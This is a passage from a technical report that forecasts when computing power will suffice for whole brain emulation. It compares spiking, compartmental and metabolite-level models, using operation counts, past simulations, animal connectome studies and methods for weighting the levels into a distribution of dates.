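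A simpler neuron model can also need as much computation as a detailed one when it has to be run accurately. In Izhikevich's comparison, his two-variable model produces about as many kinds of firing pattern as the Hodgkin-Huxley model, using 13 operations per millisecond instead of 1,200. Sandberg and Bostrom take this as a sign that modellers may find shortcuts that cut computation by two orders of magnitude. But the simple model's behaviour changes with the length of the time step, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that running it accurately can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond. In any case, simplifying the neuron model makes little difference to the total while synapses account for 98% of the computation.

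### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

Between spikes, a synapse's variables in the Tsodyks-Markram model decay exponentially towards their resting values, and a formula gives their exact values after any length of time. A program can therefore update the synapse only when a spike arrives, an approach called event-driven simulation.

Suppose each synapse receives one spike a second and catching up takes 100 operations. Simulating the synapses then takes 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 1.4 × 10^19. Simulating the neurons still takes 3 × 10^17, because the Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no such formula and the computer has to keep stepping through them. The total falls by a factor of about 44, which would make enough computing available 11 or 12 years earlier. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise expect savings of a few orders of magnitude.

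Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) conclude instead that event-driven and step-by-step simulations are about equally fast. The two claims are compatible because they compare event-driven simulation with different step-by-step programs. Sandberg and Bostrom's step-by-step program updates each neuron at every step but updates synapses only when spikes arrive. With 10,000 steps a second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and one spike a second at each synapse, a neuron needs 10,000 updates a second either way. Event-driven simulation saves a lot of computing only when compared with a program that updates every synapse at every step, as in the 2025 scenarios.

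Several things could shrink the saving. If neurons fire often, keeping track of the events takes a lot of computing. Most software for running brain models on GPUs, the chips that also run AI, still lacks good support for events. And with 10,000 compartments per neuron, synapses account for only about 2% of the total computing, so reducing the computing they need barely helps.

Some chips have event handling built in. Intel's Hala Point system, built from such chips, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, so matching the human synapse count would take about 1,300 of these systems.

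### Long-term learning

Both 2025 scenarios leave out the long-term changes in synapses that new memories require. How much computing these changes would add depends on the rule that synapses follow. Under one common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weaker if the order is reversed. The computer only has to update the synapse when one of the two neurons fires, so the rule adds little work to an event-driven model.

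That rule misses some known effects of bursts and firing rates. Models that capture more of them track the calcium entering each synapse, which changes continuously. If this doubled the operations per synapse at every step, it would add about two years. The most detailed models follow more than 30 substances in a synapse. They have about ten times as many variables as the Tsodyks-Markram model, so they might need ten times as much computing and add seven years. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that a few variables per synapse cover most of what experiments have found, though they leave open whether the full chemistry matters.

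Learning also makes slow emulations less useful. Changes in the brain take seconds to months, so Wang and Aimone would like simulations that run much faster than real time. A model running at 1/120 of real speed would take more than two years to simulate a week.

### Memory

The cost of memory limits how much money a more efficient program can save. At recent chip prices, one petabyte costs $8 million to $16 million. In the running example, the same money buys about 10^17 FLOP/s. If an emulation needs a petabyte of memory, reducing its processing much below 10^17 FLOP/s would not make it affordable much sooner. Simulating learning adds to the memory cost, because each additional 32-bit variable per synapse takes up another 0.7 petabytes.

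The computer also has to read memory quickly enough. A program that updates every synapse at every step has to read up to 3 petabytes 10,000 times a second, or about two bytes for each arithmetic operation. An H100 can read only about one byte for every 20 operations in 32-bit arithmetic. Unless the program can reuse data already on the chip, the processors would spend nearly all their time waiting for data, and a real-time emulation would need over 40 times as many chips as the arithmetic alone requires. Event-driven updates also reduce the amount of data to read, since the computer can skip synapses that have received no spikes.

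The imbalance between processing speed and bandwidth has been growing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold.

### What computers have run

We can check the operation counts against past simulations, whose running times include the time when processors are waiting. Multiplying a machine's nominal speed by the simulation's slowdown gives the speed needed to run that simulation in real time. We can then scale that figure to 170 trillion synapses.

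The most useful comparison for the detailed 2025 scenario is a model described by Sandberg and Bostrom that ran on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer in 2006. It had 22 million Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with six compartments each, and 11 billion synapses with short-term changes in strength. The machine had a nominal speed of 11.5 trillion FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Running in real time would have required about 6 million FLOP/s per synapse. Counting operations gives less than 90,000, even after adding each synapse's share of its neuron's operations. The real program therefore used about 70 times as much computing as the count implies, although a shorter time step might explain some of the difference. A human-scale version of the program would need about 10^21 FLOP/s to run in real time.

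In 2024, Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on more than 14,000 GPUs. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, calls it the closest thing so far to a true human brain model. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, so the run took about ten hours. The simplified neurons were all of one type and averaged about 600 synapses each, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the model fell far short of an emulation because it lacked data as well as computing power.

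Wang and Aimone estimate that this run used about a tenth of the 10^18 FLOP/s of an exascale machine. They conclude that today's largest computers are roughly big enough to model every synapse, but this is true only at the same slow pace. Running 170 trillion synapses in real time would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s on similar hardware, 40 times the 2008 figure for a spiking model. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to communication between the GPUs, so faster links could reduce the requirement without changing the model.

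A spiking model can run on little hardware if it doesn't have to store a particular brain. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, taking 50 days to simulate one second of activity. The program saved memory by regenerating the connections each time it needed them, which works for random wiring but not for the wiring of a real person's brain.

| Simulation | Model | Neurons | Synapses | Fraction of real speed |
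| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Izhikevich, 2005 | Spiking | 10^11 | 10^15 | 1/4,200,000 |
| Blue Gene, 2006 | Six-compartment | 2.2 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 1/5,900 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | Spiking, simplified | 8.6 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^13 | 1/120 |

### A range for each level

A forecast should therefore give each level a range of computing requirements. For a spiking model, 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP/s seems reasonable. Below 10^17, memory costs more than processing, and 10^20 allows for a program somewhat less efficient than the one Lu and colleagues ran. In the running example, this range gives crossing dates from 2033 to 2054.

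For a compartmental model, 10^18 to 10^22 is a better guess. The low end assumes a few compartments per neuron and event-driven synapses, with some allowance for inefficiency. The high end assumes a compartment for every synapse and a program that wastes most of the hardware's speed. This range gives crossing dates from 2040 to 2068. The running example uses 10^22, which matches the published 2008 table but is at the top of the range. The midpoint of 10^20 gives 2054.

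The ranges for the two levels overlap and are not independent. If the brain has six times as many synapses as Zanichelli and colleagues assume, both kinds of model need more computing. With better event-driven software, both would need less. But the number of compartments per neuron affects only the compartmental model.

Estimates of the computing needed to match human abilities by any method are a poor guide to these ranges, because a program that only has to match the brain's performance can leave out most of its inner workings. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has published one such estimate, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s as plausible.

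The metabolite-level figure should have a range at least as wide as the compartmental one. The 2008 value of 10^25 is based on the assumption that the computer updates chemicals as often as voltages, but many chemical changes are much slower. If 100 updates a second were enough for the chemicals, instead of 10,000, the requirement would fall to 10^23, and the crossing date would be 14 years earlier.

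## How probable each level of detail is

The running example gives a 40% probability to spiking models, 40% to compartmental models and 20% to metabolite-level models. These percentages affect the forecast at least as much as the range of computing requirements within each level, since the three crossing dates range from 2040 to 2089. They are also easy to misread, and there is little evidence for any particular set of them.

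### Required and sufficient levels

Each percentage is the probability that a given level of detail is the required one, meaning the coarsest at which an emulation would still work. Only one level can be the coarsest that works, so the percentages add up to 100%.

People often ask instead whether a given level would be enough, which has a different probability. If a spiking model is enough, so is a compartmental model, because it represents everything in the spiking model and more. The probability that a level is enough therefore includes every case in which something coarser would also have worked:

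P(a level suffices) = P(the required level is that level or a coarser one)

For each level, this probability is the sum of the required-level probabilities from the coarsest level up to and including that one. Subtracting each sum from the next recovers the required-level probabilities. The table shows the conversion for the running example and for a version with 10% set aside for the possibility that no feasible level works.

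| Level | Required | Suffices | Required, with 10% set aside | Suffices, with 10% set aside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking | 40% | 40% | 36% | 36% |
| Compartmental | 40% | 80% | 36% | 72% |
| Metabolite | 20% | 100% | 18% | 90% |
| No feasible level | 0% | | 10% | |

Confusing the two kinds of probability makes a forecast too late. Suppose an expert says that the three levels have a 40%, 80% and 100% chance of being enough. A forecaster who wants weights that sum to one might divide each number by the total of 220%, which gives 18%, 36% and 45%. The metabolite level then gets a weight of 45%, more than double the 20% chance the expert gives that anything finer than a compartmental model is necessary.

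A more detailed model is sure to do at least as well as a simpler one only if its values are right. It has more values to measure, and if many of them are wrong, it could do worse than a simple model with accurate values. The probabilities here are for how much detail a correct model needs, not for whether anyone can collect the data for it.

Emulation may not be feasible at any level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom list several assumptions that must hold for it to work. Brain activity must be computable, or any part that isn't must have no effect on behaviour. Researchers must understand the brain's components at the chosen level well enough to simulate them, and it must be possible to build a computer that can run the simulation. If at least one assumption fails at every level, emulation will never happen.

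That possibility is different from a very late arrival. A model of single molecules needs 10^43 FLOP/s, which $1 million would buy in 2215 if the running example's trend lasted that long, and a conditional distribution would still count an arrival then. The running example includes neither possibility, because its three weights already add up to 100%.

The weights discussed here are for an emulation of a particular person that can keep learning for months. Spiking models would deserve a higher weight if the emulation were of a generic brain and only had to run for a few minutes.

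### The 2007 workshop poll

The best-known expert opinion on the required level comes from an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop. Sandberg and Bostrom report that the consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6, the three levels in the running example. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two others suggested that an emulation might need elements of levels 8 and 9, at least at first.

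John Fiala, who introduced the scale of levels, thought it takes at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain. But he thought level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers inside cells, changes in proteins and the randomness of synapses contribute to the brain's computation.

The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thank only thirteen participants by name, including philosophers and an economist as well as neuroscientists. They were not a random sample of experts, since people who accept an invitation to plan brain emulation probably find it more feasible than their colleagues do. They had also discussed the question together for two days, so their answers were not independent. Even with a random sample, two votes out of thirteen would be compatible with anything from about 2% to 45% of the field holding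 that view.

The consensus doesn't narrow the date much either, because levels 4 to 6 span 49 years in the running example and the poll doesn't show how to divide the probability among them.

### Carlsmith's distribution

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives more detailed probabilities for the related question of how much computing is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. The report is the source of the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that Coefficient Giving published. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

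An appendix gives probabilities for a narrower case, in which the model has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain. The last column of the table gives the year in which $1 million buys the top of each range in the running example.

| Computing needed (FLOP/s) | Probability | Running total | Top of range affordable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
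| Below 10^13 | 15% | 15% | Before 2026 |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | 45% | Before 2026 |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | 75% | 2033 |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | 95% | 2061 |
| Above 10^21 | 5% | 100% | |

The second range allows about one operation each time a spike crosses a synapse. The third allows up to a hundred times as many, to cover learning and the computation in a neuron's branches. The fourth would apply if, for example, the computer had to update every synapse at every time step.

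Carlsmith's estimates are far lower than the running example's. If the probability within each range is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they imply about an 80% chance that 10^18 FLOP/s or less is enough. In the running example, that chance is only 40%, and the other 60% is on requirements of 10^22 FLOP/s or more.

Much of the gap comes from the difference between doing what a brain does and emulating one. Carlsmith illustrates this with a computer chip, NVIDIA's V100, which performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. A program that does the same work as the chip needs 10^14 FLOP/s or less, but a program that simulates the chip's transistors needs vastly more. Similarly, a compartmental model computes the voltage in every stretch of membrane, whether or not that voltage matters to the task. Carlsmith also treats all normal adult brains as equivalent, whereas an emulation has to store what makes a particular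 brain different from others.

The same difference undermines the upper limit. Carlsmith doubts that performing the brain's tasks requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s, partly because the brain's energy supply is limited. The brain runs on about 20 watts and splits at most about 10^20 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, each second. If every useful step of computation uses at least one molecule, the brain takes no more than about 10^20 such steps a second. But a computer could need more arithmetic than that to reproduce the underlying biology, because the energy limit applies only to the brain's own useful computation.

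There are two further reasons to expect higher numbers for an emulation. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are never a bottleneck, which is far from true of existing brain simulations. He also says the experts who agreed to talk were plausibly more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

Carlsmith's distribution is still useful as a best case. An emulation of a human brain could do whatever the original could do, so the minimum computing needed to match a brain's performance is no more than the minimum needed to emulate it. A forecast that gave earlier dates for emulation than Carlsmith's distribution would need a special justification.

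### Simple neurons in flies and mice

The strongest evidence for coarse models comes from fruit flies. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a spiking model of a fly's central brain, with about 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the same integrate-and-fire rule. The wiring comes from a microscope reconstruction, and a program predicts whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets. The team adjusted only one number, the strength assigned to each synapse, and took the other constants from earlier research.

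The researchers stimulated neurons in the model and compared the results with those from real flies, whose genetically altered neurons they switched on or off with light. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron to see which made the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. The model predicted that 11 types would, and 10 of them did in living flies. Of the 95 types it predicted would not, only 4 did. When the researchers shuffled the strengths of the model's connections, sugar-sensing neurons almost never triggered the feeding motor neuron, so the model's success depended on the real wiring.

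The model was right on 91% of 164 predictions of all kinds. That figure somewhat overstates its skill, because 106 of the predictions were about whether a neuron type affects the proboscis, and most types don't. Guessing "no effect" for all 106 would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the model. On the other 58 predictions, the model was right 84% of the time.

The predictions were also mostly about whether a neuron responds or matters to a behaviour, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect, although in a real brain it could quiet neurons that were already firing. The wiring came from one fly and the tests used others, so the results support a spiking model of a generic fly, not of an individual.

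*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) used even simpler neurons, which have a voltage but don't spike. Many neurons in the fly's visual system don't spike either. The model had 45,669 neurons, and its wiring came from microscope data. The researchers didn't know the properties of the individual neurons and synapses, so they set 734 parameters by training the network to detect motion in videos. They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Taken together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer.

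This model needed both the wiring and the training. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, it still got brightness right but did poorly on the direction of motion. Training can also hide missing biology, because the fitted numbers can partly make up for whatever the model leaves out. One unusually large neuron, which spans the whole region, needed many compartments because its parts act almost independently. Most of the other cells are small enough for a single voltage to describe them well, but many human neurons are too large for that.

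Mice allow a more direct comparison between levels. A group at the Allen Institute built two models of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to process what the animal sees, each with about 230,000 neurons. One uses spiking neurons throughout, while the other has about 52,000 compartmental neurons in the middle. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, every neuron in one model has a counterpart in the other with the same position, inputs and outputs, so differences in behaviour should come from the level of detail. Billeh and colleagues, who published the models in 2020, reported that the two performed similarly when compared on distributions of firing rates.

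The test was short and left out an important feature. The comparison with real mice in *Brain Modeling ToolKit* uses gratings moving in eight directions, each shown ten times for 2.5 seconds, or 200 seconds in total. It covers average firing rates and how strongly cells prefer one direction. According to *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, the compartmental neurons have passive branches, where signals spread and fade but never set off local spikes. Local spikes are one of the main reasons to think that compartments matter, so the detailed model lacked much of what might have made it better.

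Results like these should raise the weight on spiking models slightly. Suppose the fly model had a 90% chance of doing this well if spiking models are enough for humans, and a 70% chance if they aren't. The second figure is still high because feeding reflexes may need less detail than a lifetime of memories. By Bayes' rule, the weight on spiking models would rise from 40% to 0.4 × 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7), or about 46%.

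### What a single neuron computes

Studies of single neurons give more support to compartmental models. In 2021 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed compartmental model of one cortical neuron by predicting its spikes to the millisecond from its synaptic inputs. The network had seven layers and 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. A spiking model represents the same neuron with a single sum and a threshold.

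How complex an imitation of a neuron must be depends on what it has to match. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 finding by Poirazi and Mel that a network with only two layers could predict the average firing rate of a detailed neuron model. Nobody knows whether a brain's behaviour depends on the exact timing of each neuron's spikes or whether small errors average out across billions of neurons.

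The numbers of layers and parameters are also weaker evidence about biology than they seem. A four-layer network did nearly as well as a seven-layer one, and a later four-layer version had 31 million parameters, mostly because it divided time more finely.

Carlsmith scales the seven-layer network up to 10^11 neurons and gets about 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^10 per neuron. Using the operation counts in Zanichelli and colleagues' compartmental scenario, 10^10 FLOP/s would be enough to simulate a neuron with more than 14,000 compartments. Running the compartmental model itself would therefore probably take less compute than running the network that imitates it. The experiment also can't show that anything finer than a compartmental model is necessary, because the neuron that the network imitated was itself a compartmental model.

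Work on human neurons suggests how many separate parts of a neuron matter. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, describes simulations in which a human neuron's branches could produce about 25 independent local spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. Some human branches also respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A unit that only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold cannot perform this operation, called exclusive-or.

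These findings make a compartmental model more likely to be necessary for humans than the fly and mouse results alone would suggest. But they don't imply that the model needs the 10^22 FLOP/s in the running example, which assumes 10,000 compartments per neuron. With 25 compartments per neuron, the operation counts of Zanichelli and colleagues give about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which $1 million buys in 2048, compared with 2068 for 10^22 FLOP/s.

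### Signals outside the synapses

Worms provide the clearest evidence that a wiring diagram leaves something out. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms while recording the head's other neurons. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310 of them.

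They then tried to predict the size of each response with a model based on the worm's wiring. The R² score, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have scored higher. The model might have failed because it had the wrong connection strengths, so the team fitted the strengths to the data without adding any connections. The predictions improved but were still poor.

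Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well. Randi and colleagues found that some of these signals act in less than a second, so they are not just a slow background influence. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* maps one large class of these chemicals, the neuropeptides, and finds a dense "wireless" network alongside the synapses. The fly model seems to have a similar gap, since one of the neurons it got wrong, Usnea, appears to work by releasing neuropeptides.

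This counts against a model that contains only wiring and spikes, but it may not change the date much, because a model can include drifting chemicals without computing the metabolism of every compartment. If a spiking model also tracked 100 chemicals around each of 86 billion neurons, with ten operations per update and 100 updates a second, the tracking would take about 10^16 FLOP/s, only 1% of the running example's figure for a spiking model. Carlsmith also expects such signals to add little computation, because most of them are slow, infrequent and shared by groups of cells. For example, a nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide.

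To estimate dates, it makes sense to group models by how much computation they need. A spiking model with a few extra chemicals belongs with the spiking models, even though it includes something from level 6. The 20% weight on metabolite-level models should cover only the case where an emulation has to track detailed chemistry throughout every neuron.

*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, uses a simple model built from data to reproduce the activity of a core group of worm neurons involved in forward and backward movement. Matching a small group of neurons this way is easier than predicting a whole nervous system from its wiring. Still, the result suggests that some earlier models failed because measurements were missing rather than because the models were too coarse.

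### Learning and individual memories

None of these experiments tested whether a model could keep one animal's memories or go on learning for months. The fly model's synapses never change strength. The worms were immobilised, and each recording lasted 40 minutes at most. The mouse comparison used 200 seconds of gratings, and six months of a person's life is nearly 80,000 times as long.

Larger and newer models don't fill this gap. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes both a detailed worm circuit that controls a simulated body and human hemisphere models with millions of neurons and billions of synapses. But it concludes that explicit spiking models are still hard to fit to individual subjects. The long-range wiring in the human models also comes from brain scans that are too coarse to capture a person's memories.

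A better test would be to train an animal, map its brain, and build a spiking model and a compartmental model from the same map. If only the compartmental model showed the trained behaviour, spiking models would be missing something that matters. The data for this barely exist. Zanichelli and colleagues say that datasets with both wiring and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare, and that nobody has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. They recommend a "detail-first" strategy: collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, then find out which details a faithful emulation needs.

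Until someone does this, the weights remain a matter of judgement. A weight of 40% on spiking models seems reasonable for an individual human emulation, but the evidence would also allow 25% or 55%. The successes in flies and mice support 55%. A weight of 25% makes sense if memories depend on local spikes in a neuron's branches or on chemistry inside the synapse. The fly and mouse experiments hardly tested either possibility.

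### Early and mature emulations

Sandberg and Bostrom note that the first builders may use a finer level of detail than necessary because they lack experience. Similarly, the two workshop participants who mentioned levels 8 and 9 thought that most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics.

A forecast of the first emulation should then use the probability that each level is the first to work in practice, which shifts weight towards the finer levels. Suppose that in half of the cases where a spiking model would be enough, the builders don't realise it and use a compartmental model, and that in a quarter of the cases where a compartmental model is the coarsest that works, they add metabolites.

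| Level | Probability of being required | Probability of being used first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking | 40% | 20% |
| Compartmental | 40% | 20% + 30% = 50% |
| Metabolite | 20% | 10% + 20% = 30% |

In the running example, this halves the chance that $1 million buys enough computing for the first emulation by 2040, from 40% to 20%.

But builders can try a spiking model without knowing whether it is detailed enough. If a laboratory has a scanned brain in 2040 and can only afford a spiking model, it can run that model and see whether it works. It would be odd to wait 28 years for a compartmental model without trying this first. If scanning takes until the 2070s, the laboratory may well choose the compartmental model to be safe, but it can afford one by then, so the extra detail causes no delay.

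Researchers can also study smaller brains to learn which details matter. A fly has about 5 × 10^7 synapses, while the 2008 estimates for humans use 10^15. If computing needs scale with synapses, a metabolite-level model of a fly needs about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. $1 million buys that much in 2038, two years before it buys enough for a human spiking model. Researchers would therefore have enough computing power to compare all three levels in a fly before anyone attempts to emulate a human brain. Some of the lessons might not carry over, since human neurons are larger and have more complicated branches.

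The argument is strongest when an early attempt fails and nobody can tell why. A spiking emulation might behave abnormally because the level is too coarse, the scan missed something or the software has a mistake. Adding detail would rule out the first explanation but add values that could be wrong. Projects could lose years this way, even if a spiking model would have worked with better data. Moving five or ten percentage points from spiking to compartmental models seems a reasonable allowance for that delay, and the table's 20 points are probably too many.

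## Combining the levels by weight

The weighted-level method turns two lists, the crossing date of each level of detail and the probability that each is the required one, into a distribution over dates. It has four steps:

1. Give each level a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%.
2. Compute a crossing date for each level from the formula, using the same budget and the same hardware trend throughout.
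3. Put the dates in order. The chance that hardware is sufficient by a given year is the sum of the weights of all levels whose crossing date is that year or earlier.
4. Read the median and the other percentiles off this running total.

In its basic form, the method treats only the level as uncertain and gives everything else a single value, so the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### The running example in full

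With $1 million, the running example's dates are 2040 for a spiking model (40%), 2068 for a compartmental model (40%) and 2089 for a metabolite-level model (20%). The cumulative probability is zero before 2040, then jumps to 40% in 2040, 80% in 2068 and 100% in 2089. The median is therefore 2068, the 10th percentile is 2040 and the 90th percentile is 2089.

The mean is a different number:

0.4 × 2040 + 0.4 × 2068 + 0.2 × 2089 = 2061

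The crossing date closest to 2061 is seven years from it, so anyone who planned for 2061 would be wrong whichever level turned out to be required.

To measure the spread, it helps to work in orders of magnitude first. In 2026 the budget falls short by 2, 6 and 9 orders of magnitude for the three levels, and the weighted mean of these is 5. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

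0.4 × 3² + 0.4 × 1² + 0.2 × 4² = 7.2

Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 2.7 orders of magnitude. At seven years each, that is about 19 years.

Setting aside 10% for the possibility that no feasible level works leaves the median at 2068. But the mean over all scenarios is no longer defined, since some have no date. The figure of 2061 is then the mean conditional on some feasible level working.

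The median is fragile because it depends entirely on whether the spiking weight is above or below 50%, and the evidence from flies, mice and single neurons is consistent with anything from 25% to 55%. Raising the spiking weight from 25% to 49% doesn't move the median. Moving 15 percentage points from compartmental to spiking models, so that spiking has 55%, brings the median forward from 2068 to 2040, but moves the mean by only four years, to 2057. Two forecasters who nearly agree about the biology can therefore publish medians 28 years apart. Quoting the running total, as a 40% or 55% chance by 2040, is more informative.

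### Ranges instead of single values

The jumps come from giving each level a single computing requirement. If each level has a range of requirements instead, its weight spreads over a range of dates.

Suppose each requirement could be up to two orders of magnitude above or below the running example's figure, with every value in between equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The spiking dates then run from 2026 to 2054, the compartmental dates from 2054 to 2082 and the metabolite dates from 2075 to 2103. The running total of probability climbs steadily instead of jumping, and the median is 2061, the same as the mean. Raising the spiking weight to 55% now moves the median by about ten years.

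Ranges centred on the 2008 figures are too high, though. Operation counts and past simulations suggest 10^17 to 10^20 for a spiking model and 10^18 to 10^22 for a compartmental one. The range for a metabolite model, 10^21 to 10^25, is a guess that uses the 2008 figure as its upper end and the same width as the compartmental range.

| Requirement for each level | Spiking weight | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
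| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single value | 40% | 2040 | 2068 | 2089 | 2061 |
| Single value | 55% | 2040 | 2040 | 2089 | 2057 |
| Two orders either side | 40% | 2033 | 2061 | 2089 | 2061 |
| Two orders either side | 55% | 2031 | 2051 | 2089 | 2057 |
| Lower, overlapping ranges | 40% | 2038 | 2051 | 2075 | 2054 |
| Lower, overlapping ranges | 55% | 2037 | 2049 | 2075 | 2052 |

With the overlapping ranges, changing the spiking weight barely changes the date, because an efficient compartmental model can need less computing than a wasteful spiking one. The 28-year jump in the median comes mostly from using single values instead of ranges, and a forecaster can remove it with very little extra work.

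### An uncertain budget

The budget is uncertain too. Suppose it lies between $1 million and $1 billion, again with equal probability for equal stretches of a logarithmic scale, so a budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.

| Level | Weight | Crossing date with $1 billion | Crossing date with $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking | 40% | 2019 | 2040 |
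| Compartmental | 40% | 2047 | 2068 |
| Metabolite | 20% | 2068 | 2089 |

In this example, $100 million already buys a spiking model's 10^18 FLOP/s in 2026. A third of the possible budgets are above $100 million, so the formula gives a date in the past for a third of the spiking cases. A forecast of future dates has to count these cases as 2026, which puts 13% of the whole distribution in that year. The median falls from 2068 to 2052 and the mean from 2061 to 2051.

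The budget makes emulation affordable about ten years sooner on average but hardly changes the spread of the dates. When two inputs are independent, their variances add. A quantity equally likely to fall anywhere in a range has a variance of the width squared divided by 12. The budget's range is three orders of magnitude wide, so it contributes 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75, while the level contributes 7.2. The total is 7.95 before past dates are moved up to 2026, and about 91% of it comes from the level.

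That 91% depends on the single values from 2008. With the lower, overlapping ranges, the average requirements of the three levels are much closer together, so uncertainty about which level is required contributes only 2.7 squared orders of magnitude to the variance. The uncertainty within each level contributes 1.1, and the budget still contributes 0.75. Which level is required is still the largest source of uncertainty, but its share of the variance falls to 59%, and the standard deviation of the dates falls from about 20 years to 15.

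The calculation also assumes that budgets don't depend on the level of detail an emulation needs. If governments would spend more once they learned that an emulation needed a more expensive model, the late dates would become earlier by more than the early ones would, and the spread would shrink.

### Averaging FLOP/s

A forecaster might try to save work by averaging the computing requirements first and converting the average into a date. This goes badly wrong:

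0.4 × 10^18 + 0.4 × 10^22 + 0.2 × 10^25 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP/s

$1 million buys that much computing power in 2084, 23 years after the mean of the three dates. The metabolite-level model has a weight of only 20%, but it supplies 99.8% of the average because its requirement is a thousand times the next largest. Even if its weight were 1%, the average would be about 10^23 FLOP/s and the date would be 2075, later than the date for the compartmental model. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of needing a single-molecule model, which requires 10^43 FLOP/s, would move the date to 2173.

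The date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, so the forecaster should average the logarithms. The weighted mean of 18, 22 and 25 is 21, and $1 million buys 10^21 FLOP/s in 2061, which agrees with the mean of the dates. Averaging budgets directly causes the same kind of error, but a smaller one. The budgets above average about $145 million in dollars but only $32 million on the logarithmic scale, and using the first figure would make the date almost five years too early.

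### AI Impacts' estimate of human-level hardware

In 2015, Grace used a price trend to estimate dates for the same three levels, getting 2027, 2043 and 2055, but did not weight them. The running example's weights would have given a median of 2043 and a mean of 2039.

Two years later the same research project published a forecast with probabilities. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimates when hardware will perform as many computations per second as a human brain for no more than a human costs. It gives a 30% chance that this had already happened, a 45% chance that it would happen between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would happen later.

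The calculation is the crossing-date formula in different notation. The time left is the base-R logarithm of H ÷ C, where H is the performance per dollar that would match a human, C is current performance per dollar and R is the yearly growth factor. To find H, AI Impacts estimated the brain's performance at 1 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, based on how fast brains and computers pass information around. It then assumed that a person costs $100 an hour, or $2.6 million over three years, a typical lifetime for a computer. For R it used growth of 16% to 78% a year. Performance per dollar grows tenfold in about 15 years at the low rate and 4 years at the high rate.

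Combining the most extreme values of every input gave a range from 14 years ago to 41 years ahead. Using a full distribution for each input narrowed this to between 14 years ago and 22 years ahead, because the inputs are unlikely to all take their worst values at once. A second calculation, with a much broader range of estimates for the brain, gave a range from 31 years ago to 99 years ahead. AI Impacts calculated its final probabilities by giving the narrower estimates a weight of 60% and the broader ones 40%.

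In the running example, $2.6 million buys enough computing power to match the low end of the narrower brain estimate in 2023 and the high end in 2034. Both dates are earlier than all three emulation dates because even the high end is only a third of the computing power the 2008 table lists for a spiking model.

### Biological anchors

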